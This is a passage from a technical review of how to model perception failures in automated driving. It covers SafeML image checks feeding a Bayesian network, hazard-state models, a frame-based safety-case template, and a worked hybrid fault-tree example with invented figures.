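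SafeML measures the distance between the distribution of pixel values in the image and in those training images, separately for red, green and blue. It then uses resampling to estimate how often a distance this large would arise by chance. It flags the image as unfamiliar if this probability, the p-value, is 0.01 or less in any of the three colours. This rule follows the paper's equation, but one sentence of the text requires all three colours to deviate. If the p-values behave as intended, the any-colour rule wrongly flags between 1% and 3% of familiar images, or one every two to five seconds at twenty images a second. Requiring all three colours would wrongly flag at most 1%.

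The result of the check goes into a Bayesian network along with the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensor data. The network outputs probabilities for six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the critical state the car stops relying on the sign reader and falls back to simpler cruise control.

For a car driving below the recognised limit, a flag lowers the probability of "fully safe" from 42% to 2% and raises that of "critical ML failure" from 4% to 54%. Without SafeML, "fully safe" was still the network's most probable state when the classifier had misread the sign and the car was exceeding the true limit. The critical state was the most probable in all eight flagged cases that Arshadizadeh and colleagues list, including two in which the classifier had read the sign correctly.

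These eight cases produce only two sets of probabilities, one for cars below the recognised limit and one for cars above it. The network's reaction to a flag therefore follows from the tables its designers chose, so testing needs to establish whether SafeML raises flags at the right time. The classifier and the photographs are real (the German GTSRB collection, with over 50,000 images of signs), but the tests concentrated on misclassified images, so they don't give a false-alarm rate for ordinary driving. Each image gets a new verdict, so the car can recover at the next one, but the network doesn't record how long the problem has lasted. Arshadizadeh and colleagues plan to add reasoning over time.

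### From a missed hazard to an accident

Researchers at Intel and partners have built models that link perception errors to collisions. The simplest is the multiplication by Oboril and colleagues described earlier. In recordings of German motorways, a miss would cause a collision during about 20% of the time overall, falling from 31% at 80 to 100 km/h to 12% above 130 km/h. A target of one collision per million hours therefore allows one hazardous miss per 200,000 hours. The multiplication assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. This may not hold in dense traffic, which brings cars closer together and also hides them from the sensors.

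*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) replaces the multiplication with a set of states. The car starts with no hazard present. When one appears, the car either perceives it or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard can disappear, cause an accident, or be perceived late, which can still end in an accident. Another state covers false alarms. The car can leave every state except the accident, so the model includes recovery.

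The researchers took the timing of hazards from more than 16,000 examples in the motorway recordings. A hazard lasts 4.2 seconds on average, and the next one begins about 18 seconds later. To find how long a miss lasts, they ran a lidar detector, PointPillars, on the public Lyft dataset. Misses lasted from a few frames to about 50. They had no data on the chance that a hazard leads to an accident, so they tried a range of values.

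If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, the model gives an accident probability of almost 2% over 9,100 hours. The car meets about 1.46 million hazards in that time and overlooks about 146 of them. Under the assumed values, about one overlooked hazard in 9,000 ends in an accident, so the probability of an accident is about 1.6%. By contrast, Salvi and colleagues assumed that every miss of a relevant car causes a crash.

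Popov and colleagues also report that the length of a miss has a negligible effect on safety. They tried average lengths of 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 seconds, and the three curves coincide. This result follows from the model's assumption that the chance of an accident is a fixed number, applied when the miss ends, however long it lasted. The model therefore leaves out the main consequence of a longer miss, which is a higher chance of a crash. If every miss longer than 1.4 seconds caused a crash instead, 17%, 42% and 65% of misses would end in a crash for the three averages, respectively.

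The 2025 extension, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, divides driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, above or below 15 metres per second, and braking for a hazard or not. The rates of moving between states come from recorded human driving. The paper then lets perception fail in only one braking state at a time, with the same miss probability each time. Failures during fast driving between intersections contributed most to serious accidents, so the paper recommends improving perception there first. The states describe the road and the speed. An engineer could add glare or fog to the model, but would need a source for the miss probabilities in each, and the paper's own miss probabilities are assumptions.

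### Bounding a sequence by its frames

Salay and colleagues took their miss rates from a real detector. Their safety-case template starts from a hazardous sequence of errors and works down to errors that a tester can count in single frames. Between the two levels it splits encounters by conditions that affect only perception, such as light or crowding:

$$P(\text{sequence}\mid\text{scenario}) = \sum_j P(\text{sequence}\mid\text{scenario},\,\text{condition}_j)\;P(\text{condition}_j\mid\text{scenario})$$

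Their worked case uses the stopped car and the threshold of 14 misses described earlier, but the misses can fall anywhere in an approach of up to 55 frames. They tested PointPillars on street scenes from the KITTI dataset, separating crowded scenes from the rest:

| | Not crowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
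| Probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 0.000011 | 0.000089 |

The total is about one hazardous sequence in 10,000 encounters. If a car had an encounter every 500 metres and every such sequence ended in a crash, it would crash about once every 5,000 kilometres. Crowded scenes contribute almost nine tenths of the total, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. This is because 67 frames leave a wide margin of error, which the binomial formula magnifies. A developer should therefore test more crowded frames before trying to improve the detector.

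The binomial formula again assumes independent misses, which Salay and colleagues accept only for typical cars. If the detector missed one unusual car in 10,000 from start to finish, the total would double. They propose separate formulas for typical and unusual cars. In principle, the template could use any model of bursts here, including the two-state chain.

No proposal passes all four tests with measurements from real perception:

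| Model | Depends on the scene | Recovery | Duration | Shared causes | Real perception data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency trees | Yes, without numbers | No | No | If drawn as a separate event | Real detector, no measurements |
| Fuzzy cause trees | Yes, by degree | Not an aim | Not an aim | Conditions can interact | Running example only |
| D2T2 | Through shared states | Yes | Inside a dependency group | Yes | None |
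| State/event fault trees | If the engineer adds states for it | Yes | Yes | If the engineer adds states for them | None |
| Causal Bayesian networks | Yes | No | No | Yes | Invented tables |
| Platooning network | Flags unfamiliar images | At the next image | No | One classifier only | Real photographs of signs |
| Hazard-state models | By road and speed | Yes | No effect on the chance of an accident | No separate channels | Lengths of misses only |
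| Safety-case template | Yes | Within an encounter | Counts misses | One detector in the worked case | Single frames |

### A worked hybrid

An engineer can combine several of these ideas with a dynamic fault tree. The tree covers permanent hardware failures, which it models well, and a separate model supplies the rate of hazardous perception episodes for each driving condition. The engineer solves the tree once per condition and weights the results by how often each condition occurs.

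Suppose a car has a camera channel and a lidar channel, each with its own computer, and that either channel can brake for a pedestrian. The car checks both computers before each one-hour trip, and the weather doesn't change during the trip. Each computer fails at 10,000 FIT and the steering motor at 10 FIT. All the figures in this example are invented.

```
Harm during the trip                            [OR]
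├── Steering motor fails
├── Both computers fail                         [AND]
├── Camera computer fails, then lidar misses    [AND, with SEQ]
├── Lidar computer fails, then camera misses    [AND, with SEQ]
└── Both channels miss the same pedestrian      (from the perception model)
```

A miss here means a whole episode, long enough that the car can no longer stop. The car meets one pedestrian an hour, so the probability of a miss per encounter is also the rate per hour:

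| | Clear | Low sun | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trips | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Camera channel misses | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| Lidar channel misses | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |
| Both miss the same pedestrian | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ |

In clear weather and in low sun, the last row is the product of the two rows above it. In fog it is ten times that product, because thick fog impairs both channels more than thin fog does.

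For a computer that fails at rate λ and a remaining channel that misses at rate m, the probability of that sequence within a trip of length T is about λmT²/2. In low sun, a failed lidar computer followed by a camera miss gives 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² / 2, or 5 × 10⁻⁸. The tree's results, in FIT, are:

| Cause of harm | Clear | Low sun | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering motor | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both computers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
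| One computer fails, then the other channel misses | 0.6 | 50 | 55 |
| Both channels miss | 1 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Total | 12 | 160 | 100,000 |

The average weighted by share of trips is about 2,000 FIT, and fog accounts for 99% of it. If the manufacturer doesn't allow automated driving in fog, the average over the remaining trips falls to 24 FIT. An engineer who put the average miss rates into a single tree and treated the channels as independent would get 48 FIT with fog included, about a fortieth of the correct average of 2,000 FIT.

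The dynamic part of the tree matters most in low sun, where nearly a third of the risk comes from a broken computer followed by a miss. Replacing the sequence enforcers with plain AND gates would double that contribution. If a car's lidar computer has just failed, another hour of driving carries a risk of one in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in low sun.

The perception figures are the hardest to establish. About 30,000 recorded encounters in fog without a joint miss would support the value of 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. The value of 10⁻⁹ for clear weather would need three billion encounters, so it depends on the assumption that the channels are independent in those conditions.

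The mix of conditions also differs from car to car. *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) proposes estimating the accident probability in each condition from the whole fleet, and how often a car meets that condition from the car's own records. Popov tested the idea only on contrived examples, because the accident databases he examined lacked the detail needed. In the hybrid, a car that drives in fog on 10% of its trips would average about 10,000 FIT, five times the fleet's figure.

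To model weather that changes during a trip, the engineer can divide the trip into hours and start each hour with the hardware failures left over from the last. The software for the BMW trees supports this by letting analysts mark parts as already failed. Suppose an hour of low sun follows an hour of clear weather. The lidar computer fails in the clear hour with probability 10⁻⁵, and the camera channel then misses a pedestrian in the second hour with probability 10⁻². This sequence adds 10⁻⁷ to the risk of the second hour, which is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ if both computers are working when it begins.
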